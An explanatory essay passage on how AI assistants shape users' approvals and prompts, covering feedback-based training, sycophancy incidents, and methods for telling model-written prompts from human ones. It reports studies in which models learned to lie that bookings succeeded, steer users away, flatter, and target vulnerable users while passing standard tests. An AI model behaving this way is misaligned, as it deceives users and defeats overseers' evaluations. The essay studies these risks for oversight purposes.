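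A veto works only if the user sees a reason to use it. Influenced users refuse 20 bad actions where unaided users would have refused 45, and nothing identifies the 25 additional actions they allow as ones they might have refused.

A user can also veto an action only when the model proposes it. When a programmer types "Delete the old session table", the programmer has nothing to veto, and only the model is in a position to object. If the model also wrongly treats the table as unused, it has no basis for objecting.

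Refusing a single action may not be enough either. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A programmer who refuses to delete the session table, but does not correct the assumption that the cache handles every login, is likely to see other proposals based on the same assumption and may approve one of them.

Users could protect their judgment by making decisions before the agent starts work, when nothing in the session has influenced them. Yan tested a version of this with 35 people. Before a simulated day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

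When people set rules in advance, about 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks took place, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve each action individually. Those who set rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, they were asked about 199 of the actions that went beyond the tasks during the day, and they approved 133. The experiment does not establish why they approved so many. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

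Only 16 of the rules were "never" rules, but they blocked 31 actions without anyone being asked again. The assistant had the least chance to influence these rules, because people had set them before it proposed anything.

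## When users' reactions are used to train the model

A user's approval can affect more than the action it permits, because some developers use reactions like this to train the model. Such training can reward a model for influencing its users even if nobody intends it to. It works as a loop:

1. The model sends the user a reply or a suggestion.
2. The user reacts with a rating, a click or a next message.
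3. Software turns the reaction into a score, called a reward.
4. Training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.

The developer then gives users the updated model and uses their reactions to it as data for the next round of training. Training a model by rewarding its outputs is called reinforcement learning.

Cursor trains its Tab completions this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

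0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's real formula is more complicated. Training with it produced a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

A model could raise p, the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion, by predicting more accurately what programmers want or by changing what they want to suit its suggestions. The formula rewards both equally, though prediction is surely easier for a few words of code.

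### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem before chatbots were common. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. For example, an algorithm that predicts clicks on a news site can improve its accuracy by making readers' interests more predictable or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

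In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the training method would not find that behaviour even after extensive training, and revealed if it would. Scoring each output only by its immediate result can hide an incentive to change users, because the benefit of changing them comes later.

Krueger and colleagues showed how easily a change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. They had a program predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was always zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable, and so easier to predict, in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn this trick. When the researchers ran several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often learned it, even though the scoring had not changed.

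Companies also select among versions of their models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, but Meta also tested each new version on users for seven days and measured how many of them engaged with it and how much. Changing users over a week would earn a model no extra reward in training but could improve its results in the test. Meta deployed only eight versions after the launch, which is weak selection compared with the experiment, so it is possible but not shown that the tests favored models that changed their users.

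Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This removed the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### Preferences before and after

It is not obvious how to score a model that changes what its users want. Suppose a programmer wants a coding agent to ask before each of two changes, and scores it +1 for asking and −1 for going ahead. If the agent goes ahead with the first change, it also explains how much time this saved. The explanation wins the programmer over, and they now score going ahead at +4. With these invented numbers, the better agent depends on which preferences count:

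| Preferences used for scoring | Agent asks both times | Agent goes ahead both times |
|---|---|---|
| Those the programmer had before | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Those the programmer has at each step | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Those the programmer has afterwards | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Training on reactions as they arrive uses the middle row, so it favours the agent that talks the programmer out of checking its work. That may be fine if the changes were trivial and the programmer was right to stop caring about them. Otherwise, training has rewarded the agent for weakening a check on itself.

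Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They let the score R for an action a depend on the person's state of mind, θ. In simplified notation, the first two rows of the table are:

preferences before: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₀)

preferences at each step: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁)

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He initially rates this −100, but +100 once he believes them. Over more than two steps, the system gets the highest total score from him by always turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

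Using Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he had believed conspiracy theories from the start, the system would keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. Mathematics alone cannot settle which preferences should count, because influence that seems undesirable in one story can seem welcome in another with the same numbers.

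*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits based on people's meta-preferences, which include their preferences about how far a system may shift what they want. The programmer might be happy for evidence, but not flattery, to affect whether they want to check each change. These limits work only if the model hasn't influenced the meta-preferences too.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study repeated training on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

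The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence if they were likely to reward its support. It also agreed with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, it left out the drawbacks. This made them more likely to go ahead, which led to better ratings in the simulation.

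The clearest example of a model changing what users want is a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings if it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it talked users out of the trip instead, so they had no reason to complain about not getting a ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

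Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from them, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful replies, but behaved normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training, so a developer who relied on these tests could have missed the problem.

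This is good evidence that training can produce such strategies when they earn better ratings, but not that real users would reward them. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, and they call this set-up unrealistic. They did not test real people, partly for ethical reasons. Still, the 2% result means that the problem could occur even if most users gave sensible ratings.

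### Ratings from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart emojis. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so Meta trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

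The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model had learned to say goodbye too soon. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

The choice of which reaction to reward therefore affects what users type next. Training on hearts favoured replies that ended conversations, while rewarding the model for keeping users talking would presumably favour questions and offers. Nie and colleagues had a model predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, but they used the predictions only to help select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Rewarding continued conversation could produce more offers of the kind that ChatGPT users increasingly followed after May 2024, though that rise is not evidence of such training.

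OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users who tried the model before release liked it, so their reactions did not reveal the problem, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

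OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. The update included several changes at once, so the explanation does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also describes only the model's behavior and does not address whether users' preferences changed.

OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This might discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues show that rewarding reactions over a long enough period can create an incentive to influence people, because the model has more time to benefit from having changed them. In the programming example, the agent lost a point by not asking the first time and made it back only at the second step.

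Experiments support OpenAI's view that ratings can favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, and trusted the sycophantic model more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss political topics with one of four versions of the same model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

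On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so training a model on their ratings would make it less like the accurate version.

The agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the version without instructions, so training on these ratings would not necessarily make an ordinary model more sycophantic. The version people used also did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, which suggests that people can favor flattery in their ratings even when it has no measurable effect on what they believe.

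### Training the suggestions themselves

Suggested prompts are more directly exposed to this incentive than replies, because their purpose is to become the user's next message. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how Alibaba trained the clickable suggestions in a shopping assistant. They argue against relying on clicks alone, because a new product gets too few and people may click on a suggestion that is misleading or that the assistant can't answer.

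Their system first learns from suggestions that users clicked. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores each suggestion on three qualities:

reward = answerability × factuality × information gain

The scores are multiplied, so a suggestion that fails completely on one quality scores zero overall. The share of test cases in which every suggestion met all three standards rose from 36.7% for the original model to 86.1%.

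This reward should discourage clickbait, but it does not distinguish suggestions that serve a user's existing preference from those that create a new one. Information gain measures whether a suggestion refines or extends the user's request, for example by adding a brand or a budget. When a shopper asks for headphones, a suggestion for a particular brand under $100 can score well even if the shopper had no brand or price in mind.

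Sun and colleagues also judged success partly by engagement and sales. Compared with an earlier version that also used reinforcement learning, the final system increased a measure of chat activity by 6.81% and the number of orders by 8.47%. The increase in orders could mean either that shoppers found what they wanted more easily or that they bought things they would not otherwise have wanted.

### Learning from the next message

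Researchers have recently begun training models on users' follow-up messages, which contain more information than clicks. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A model trained on such messages would learn mostly from corrections, so training would not penalize mistakes that users don't notice.

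Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the next message without first converting it into a rating. They show the model that message and calculate how likely it would then have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the original reply:

token's score = log [P(token, given the conversation and the next message) ÷ P(token, given the conversation alone)]

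Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects. Given the objection, the words after "Yes" become less likely, so they get negative scores and training discourages them. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on each of the five tests.

Hindsight has a weakness, though, because the person who writes the next message has already read the reply. If a reply persuades the programmer that nothing uses the old session table, the programmer may next ask the model to delete it, and nothing in that message would count against the reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which also treats next messages as evidence of how satisfied a user is, acknowledges that a user's goals may change during a conversation.

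Neither weakness matters much if developers don't train on users' next messages, and most probably don't. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that conversations with users are "typically discarded", and Jin and colleagues write that developers mainly use fixed sets of expert-annotated examples. Even in the WildChat experiment, older OpenAI models had written the replies, so the model being trained was not learning from its own influence on users.

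Training on paid annotators' judgments doesn't remove the incentive, because a model can mislead annotators too, as happened with the students who approved incorrect programs. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular annotator, which makes that person's weaknesses harder to exploit.

Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training a coding agent on real users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At one point the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward could not penalise the agent for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Training had affected what users typed next, because the agent's questions called for answers, but there is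 no sign that it changed what users wanted.

These companies disclose much about which reactions they use. OpenAI also lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the things its rewards cover, but does not say how much weight each gets. The companies' measurements are harder to interpret. Cursor reports that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, which could mean that the code improved or that programmers complained less about the same code. The agent's edits also remained in users' projects 2.28% more often, which favours the first explanation, although people sometimes keep code they have not read closely.

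## Telling the origin of a prompt from its text

Training on users' reactions and relying on their approvals would both be safer if developers could tell which prompts came from the model. If an application doesn't record how a user entered a prompt, developers have only the text to go on. They can look for general signs of machine writing, test for a statistical watermark in the choice of words, or compare the prompt with the user's earlier writing. All three methods work much better on essays than on prompts.

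### Detecting machine writing

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, while others are general language models asked for a verdict. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best general models now match the trained detectors. The study used 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, averaging about 750 words. Three frontier models correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written the prose 94–95% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people.

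The models also judged who had come up with the ideas, and the best were right about 90% of the time. The stories most like "Clear stale sessions too" are those that a person wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. In a smaller sample of these stories, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as the AI's 98% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. (Every score for these stories is a multiple of two, which suggests a sample of only about 50.) In one fable about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI because of the stock plot and stated moral, and the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". A four-word prompt offers fewer of these clues, because it has no plot and little room for slips.

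Identifying the particular model was harder. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. It named the exact model for 11% of all texts, and for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The particular model matters because a prompt counts as model-originated here only if it came from the model the user is talking to. A programmer who pastes another model's second opinion into Claude Code is bringing in an outside view, but a detector that only separates humans from AI would flag the pasted text just as it would flag Claude Code's own suggestions.

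Researchers who build simulated users have tested AI-text detectors on prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used the commercial detector Pangram on opening prompts of 50 to 200 tokens. On average, Pangram gave real users' prompts a 90% likelihood of being human. Prompts from GPT-4o playing a user got 3%, but those from a small model trained on real users' messages got 80%. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer version of Pangram. Real users' prompts scored 85%, those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 8%, and those from the researchers' own user-trained model 59%. Detectors therefore seem to recognise the style of an AI assistant more than machine writing in general, and a developer could train a suggestion feature to write like a user.

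Both teams avoided very short messages, and Gul and colleagues joined each user's messages together until they passed 100 words. Many detectors score every token, for example by how predictable a language model finds it, and then average the scores. Tokens vary a lot, so the average for a short passage is mostly noise. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the length that such a detector needs:

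tokens needed = (1/ρ) × [(aσ₀ + bσ₁) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much the scores vary. a and b depend on the acceptable error rates, and ρ, which is at most 1, corrects for dependence between neighbouring tokens. Halving the gap between the two averages quadruples the length required. For one simple detector, Janga and Zhan estimate that catching 80% of machine text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text would take about 1,100 tokens.

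They also tested three detectors on short passages, setting each to flag about 5% of human text. With 200 tokens, the detectors caught 36% to 59% of machine text. With ten tokens, they caught 3% to 11%, and two of the three did worse than random flagging. With a threshold designed for long text, Binoculars, the best of the three, wrongly flagged 29% of the ten-token human passages rather than about 5%.

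Frontier models may do better on short text, but "Run the tests" is the same three words whether a person or a model wrote it. Style doesn't help either, because Claude Code's suggestion is casual, terse and under-specified, qualities that *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lists among the signs that a chatbot message came from a real person.

### Watermarks

Developers can watermark a model's text to make it easier to identify. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, introduced a well-known method. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

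Suppose watermarking software labels half the vocabulary green and multiplies the odds of each green token by 4.5. This raises a 50% chance that the next token is green to about 82%. In 100 tokens of human text, about 50 should be green by chance. The probability of 70 or more is about 1 in 25,000, so a text with 70 is almost certainly watermarked.

Watermark detection doesn't work for a prompt as short as "Run the tests". All three words would be green, meaning favoured by the watermark, one time in eight by chance. To get below a 1% chance of a false alarm, a prompt needs at least seven tokens, all green. The model also has little choice of words. If "tests" has a 99% chance of following "Run the", it still has at least a 95% chance after the watermarking software favours other words. *TTMark* (2026) identifies this lack of choice as critical in short passages, and proposes watermarking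 pairs of tokens to get more signal from predictable text.

Watermarks are already in wide use. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, Anthropic has adapted it for Claude, and OpenAI has its own method, textGrain. Anthropic's marking also covers Claude Code, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude generated text*. Anthropic warns that its mark may be undetectable in text that is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). The mark can also appear in text that Claude only proofread, so a watermark in a prompt doesn't show that the idea came from the model.

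The pasted five-step plan is a much better candidate for watermark detection because it is long. The watermark is in the choice of words, so it would survive even if the programmer retyped the plan word for word.

However, false alarms are more common than the advertised rates suggest. Dao and colleagues point out that many guarantees are averages over all possible keys, while a company uses only one. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false alarm rate is 1%, but a company with a bad key has a rate of 10%. SynthID's detector sets its threshold using a sample of unwatermarked text, and the threshold fails if the text it later checks is of another kind. Prompts to coding agents often include code, and when Dao and colleagues ran their version of the detector on Python code, the false alarm rate exceeded the advertised 1% for every key.

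Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for watermarks whose guarantee is an average over keys. To keep false alarms to 1% overall, the threshold could be as low as 0.0025%. At that level, the shortest prompt that could pass the test in the half-green example would grow from seven tokens to 16.

### Editing or composing

If a programmer writes a rough prompt and asks a model to tidy it, the idea is still the programmer's, even if the model chose the wording. Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, designed a watermark that records whether the model was editing or composing. The model classifies the request as one or the other, and the software then favours the set of words assigned to that role. A later test counts the words from each set and picks the role with the stronger evidence,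 or neither if both counts could be due to chance.

With a small Llama model and texts based on human passages of 100 to 500 words, the watermark distinguished edited from composed text 98% of the time. With the even smaller GPT-2, the figure was 80%. Five ordinary detectors scored between 51% and 85% on the Llama texts, but these scores understate how well some of them can separate the two kinds of text, because Chang and colleagues assumed that composed text would get higher machine-likeness scores than edited text. For one detector the order was nearly always the reverse, so reversing its classifications would have made it quite accurate.

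In tests by Desai and colleagues, frontier models could often recognise AI editing without a watermark. When an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, the models attributed the ideas to the person at least 96% of the time in the smaller sample, but detected the AI's prose only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of these edits were very light, changing a median of 2% of the words. Whether such a text counts as AI-written depends partly on the definition, and Pangram's differs from the one used in these tests.

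### Comparing a prompt with the user's earlier writing

Someone who has a user's earlier messages can check whether a new one matches their style. The traditional approach, stylometry, builds a profile of each writer from features such as punctuation and the frequency of common words. Models also have stylistic profiles. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's writing favours nouns over verbs and varies less in style across kinds of writing than people's does.

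Desai and colleagues found that, without any writing samples, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. When it had a list of possible reviewers, it identified the reviewer for 76% of a subset of 2,000. Telling whether a prompt came from the user or the model should be easier, because there are only two candidates.

To identify authors, Fable 5.2 relied on having seen a lot of their writing in training. It also did worse on shorter texts, identifying who wrote 43% of stories over 4,000 words but 14% of those under 500. Word frequencies mean little in a short prompt. "The" makes up a third of the words in "Run the tests", far more than in anybody's normal writing.

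A user's earlier prompts are also a poor sample of their style if some were accepted suggestions, or if the user has picked up the chatbot's wording. Models can imitate people too. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 166 Reddit users whom it knew and could recognise. For 45% of these users, it then mistook at least one of its imitations for the user's own writing. A model that drafts next-prompt suggestions can read the user's messages in the same conversation, so it may imitate their style without being asked.

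### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company checks 10,000 prompts, of which 2,000 originated with a model. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,800 prompts that came from a model and 400 that came from users, so about 18% of its 2,200 flags are wrong.

That share depends on how common model-originated prompts are and how well the detector works on short text. The last two rows below use the rates at which Binoculars caught machine text in Janga and Zhan's tests:

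| Detector | Model-originated prompts, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| The same | 200 | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 2,000 | About 1,180 | 400 | 25% |
| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 2,000 | About 210 | 400 | 66% |

A detector as accurate on prompts as Gemini 4 Carbon was on long documents would wrongly flag about one of the users' 8,000 prompts. Nobody has shown that such accuracy is possible for prompts of a few words.

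A detector would probably wrongly flag some users more often than others. When Janga and Zhan set one threshold for three kinds of text, a detector with an overall false alarm rate of about 5% wrongly flagged 13% of 50-token Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages. Earlier research they cite found that several detectors tend to flag non-native speakers' writing. An overseer who discounted flagged approvals might therefore repeatedly discount the same people's decisions.

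### When two histories leave the same text

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent that a person has set up with private instructions. They argue that an outsider cannot tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own initiative or because its operator told it to.

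Any post that an agent might write on its own could also result from an operator's instructions, at the same time and in the same community. A classifier that uses only what an outsider can observe must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this non-identifiability and present it as a conjecture with a supporting argument.

The same argument applies when a model prompts a person. A programmer who accepts the model's suggestion "Run the tests" sends the same message as one who types it from habit. Outsiders on Moltbook can't see what a person told the agent. An investigator with the full conversation from a coding session can see what the model wrote, but not what the programmer was already thinking or would have thought without the model.

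However, when two histories are both possible, one can still be more likely than the other. As with approvals, the relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the model would produce the text divided by the probability that the user would.

The text of a single prompt can't establish its origin with certainty, but it can make some guesses better than others. A hurried programmer could type a polished five-step plan unaided, but a model is much more likely to produce one, so such a plan is strong evidence that a model wrote it. A programmer and a model may be about equally likely to write "Run the tests". If so, the text provides almost no evidence of which one wrote it.

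Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that timing can help. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write instructions, it probably acted on its own, although a slow response proves nothing. Similarly, if a long prompt arrives two seconds after a reply, the user probably hasn't just typed it, which is one reason to keep keystroke and paste records. The order of messages can help too. "The login page is slow" came before the model had written anything in the session, so the model's replies in that session could not have shaped it.

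Groups can also differ even when individual cases are unclear. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted agents by signals such as reputation and verified email, and found that the groups behaved differently. They didn't know which agents were following instructions, so they couldn't tell from this how many were. But a company that controls who sees suggestions can estimate how the suggestions affect users as a group.

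### Prompts the user typed in full

The programmer typed every word of "Clear stale sessions too" and "Delete the old session table". A perfect detector would correctly classify both prompts as human-written, a watermark test should correctly find no watermark, and both prompts would match the programmer's earlier style.

Judging the ideas separately is unlikely to help. Fable 5.2 could recognise a model's ideas in a story because the story contained many of the model's choices. Each of these prompts contains only one decision, and the programmer's reason for deleting the table isn't in the text.

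## Recording where each part of a prompt came from

An application can record where a prompt's words came from as the user enters them, instead of inferring it later from the text. When the programmer presses Tab to accept "Run the tests", the software that inserts those words can mark them as suggested in a provenance record, which shows where each part of a text came from and how the user entered it.

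### From keystrokes to labels

While someone writes a prompt, the software can log each of these events and when it happened:

- The user types or deletes a character.
- The user pastes text.
- The user accepts all or part of a completion.
- The user accepts a next-prompt suggestion, then sends it unchanged or edits it.
- The user presses a button that inserts or sends text.

Pasting is the hardest to interpret, because the application receives the text but usually can't tell where the user copied it from. A chat application can often find the source by searching all the model's earlier replies. It would find the programmer's five-step plan word for word in one of them. A paragraph from a colleague's email or advice from a different chatbot would match nothing.

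The software then turns these events into labels on stretches of text. Suppose the programmer accepts "Run the tests." and types "login" before the last word. The prompt now has three labelled stretches:

| Characters | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | "Run the " | Suggestion |
| 9–14 | "login " | Typed |
| 15–20 | "tests." | Suggestion |

Before the edit, a single label covered characters 1 to 14. The new word split that label in two and moved the second part forward six characters, so the software has to update the labels' positions after every change.

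An application can store the labels in a separate field next to the prompt and leave the prompt as ordinary text. The labels are lost if any program that stores or forwards the prompt drops that field. If the programmer copies the prompt into another application, usually only the text is copied, and a new record there would show one long paste.

### Research editors that keep a record

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) provides a detailed set of such logs. In the study, 63 people wrote 830 stories and 615 essays in an editor connected to OpenAI's GPT-3. Writers could press Tab to see five suggestions, then pick one or keep typing. The editor logged 13 kinds of event, including insertions, deletions, cursor movements, and the opening and closing of the suggestion menu. Each entry includes the time and a copy of the text at that moment, so anyone can replay a session keystroke by keystroke.

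The log also records whether each insertion came from the writer or from GPT-3. On average, people wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. Other researchers can use the same logs to study other questions. For example, *Ink and Algorithm* (2024) used them to study how people's collaboration with the model develops over time.

Lee and colleagues also used the logs to trace some ideas, by looking for names of people, places and other specific things that first appeared in a suggestion the writer had accepted. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers later reused 20% of those names. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John", and the writer built the plot around him. The writer typed the later mentions, so a label on each stretch of text would mark them as the writer's, but the full log shows that the character came from the model. The term "stale sessions"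 reached the programmer's prompt in the same way. Names are unusually easy to trace, and Lee and colleagues say their method probably underestimates GPT-3's contribution because many ideas don't involve a new name.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when writers can see the record as they work. Their editor, HaLLMark, highlights text pasted from a GPT-4 reply, links it to the prompt that produced it, and shows what percentage of the text the AI wrote. Writers can mark other passages as "AI-influenced" by hand. The researchers had tried to detect influence automatically, by measuring how much a rewritten passage overlapped with the model's replies and by using an OpenAI classifier, but found both methods too unreliable.

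Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in an ordinary editor with the same model. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others. The writers marked another 2.99% of the HaLLMark text as AI-influenced.

The model's real influence may have fallen by less than this. Hoque and colleagues counted AI text as the writer's own once the writer reworded it. One participant said the highlighting and the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". The writers also sent the model about as many prompts in HaLLMark as in the ordinary editor, so they probably read about as much of its writing. Part of the visible record's effect may have been to make them reword the model's ideas. If an employer discounted prompts that staff had accepted from suggestions, some people would probably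 start retyping the suggestions in their own words, which would make the record less accurate.

### What Grammarly's record gets wrong

Grammarly Authorship, which came out in August 2024, applies the same approach to everyday writing, especially students' essays. It distinguishes typed text from text pasted from a web page or from an unknown source such as a private browsing window, according to Grammarly. It also has categories for AI-generated text and for text that the user has changed with Grammarly's own AI, as Chapman University's *Grammarly Authorship Is Now Available to the Chapman Community* (2024) explains. The report shows how long the writer took and whether they worked over several sessions (Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship*). A student can share it with an instructor, who sees a breakdown of sources, colour-coded text and a replay of the writing, as described in St.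 John's University's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission?*

The evidence on Grammarly Authorship's accuracy comes from individual users. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills found that it labelled text copied from ChatGPT and Claude as AI but wrongly marked dictated text as pasted. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticised its labels. Grammarly's parent company responded that it was changing how reports display "humanized" text and working on labelling text from Google's Gemini correctly. A tool that recognises AI text by where the user copied it from has to be updated for each new chatbot.

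Dictation would cause the same trouble for prompts. People can dictate to coding agents, and dictation software often inserts a whole phrase at once, which looks like a paste. Searching the model's replies for the inserted text would help, because dictated text would normally match none of them.

Retyping causes the opposite error, because copied words look original when someone types them by hand. Authorship reports include a label for an "unnatural typing pattern", according to Brafton's *Can Google Docs Grammarly Actually Tell What Text Is AI-Generated vs Human-Created?* People presumably pause and revise less when copying than when composing. But someone who knows exactly what they want to say also types steadily, and a script can imitate pauses. A chat application has an easier task than Grammarly, because it already holds the text that the user might be copying. If the programmer retyped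 the five-step plan word for word, it would match the earlier reply as closely as a pasted copy would. The application would miss only retyped text that came from somewhere else or that the programmer had reworded.

### Suggestions in Qwen Code

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, also suggests next prompts, and its developers have published notes on how they record what happens to the suggestions. Tab or the right arrow key puts the suggestion in the prompt box, while Enter sends it immediately (Qwen's *Followup Suggestions*). The software blocks most one-word suggestions but allows common commands, including "yes". A user could approve a model's offer with one keypress, sending a "yes" that the model wrote. Someone reading only the conversation could not tell whether the user had typed it.

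Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists a ten-field log entry for each suggestion but doesn't name the fields. It also lists code that tracks keystrokes and reports what happened to the suggestion. It rates this logging as fully aligned with Claude Code's, which suggests that Anthropic records something similar.

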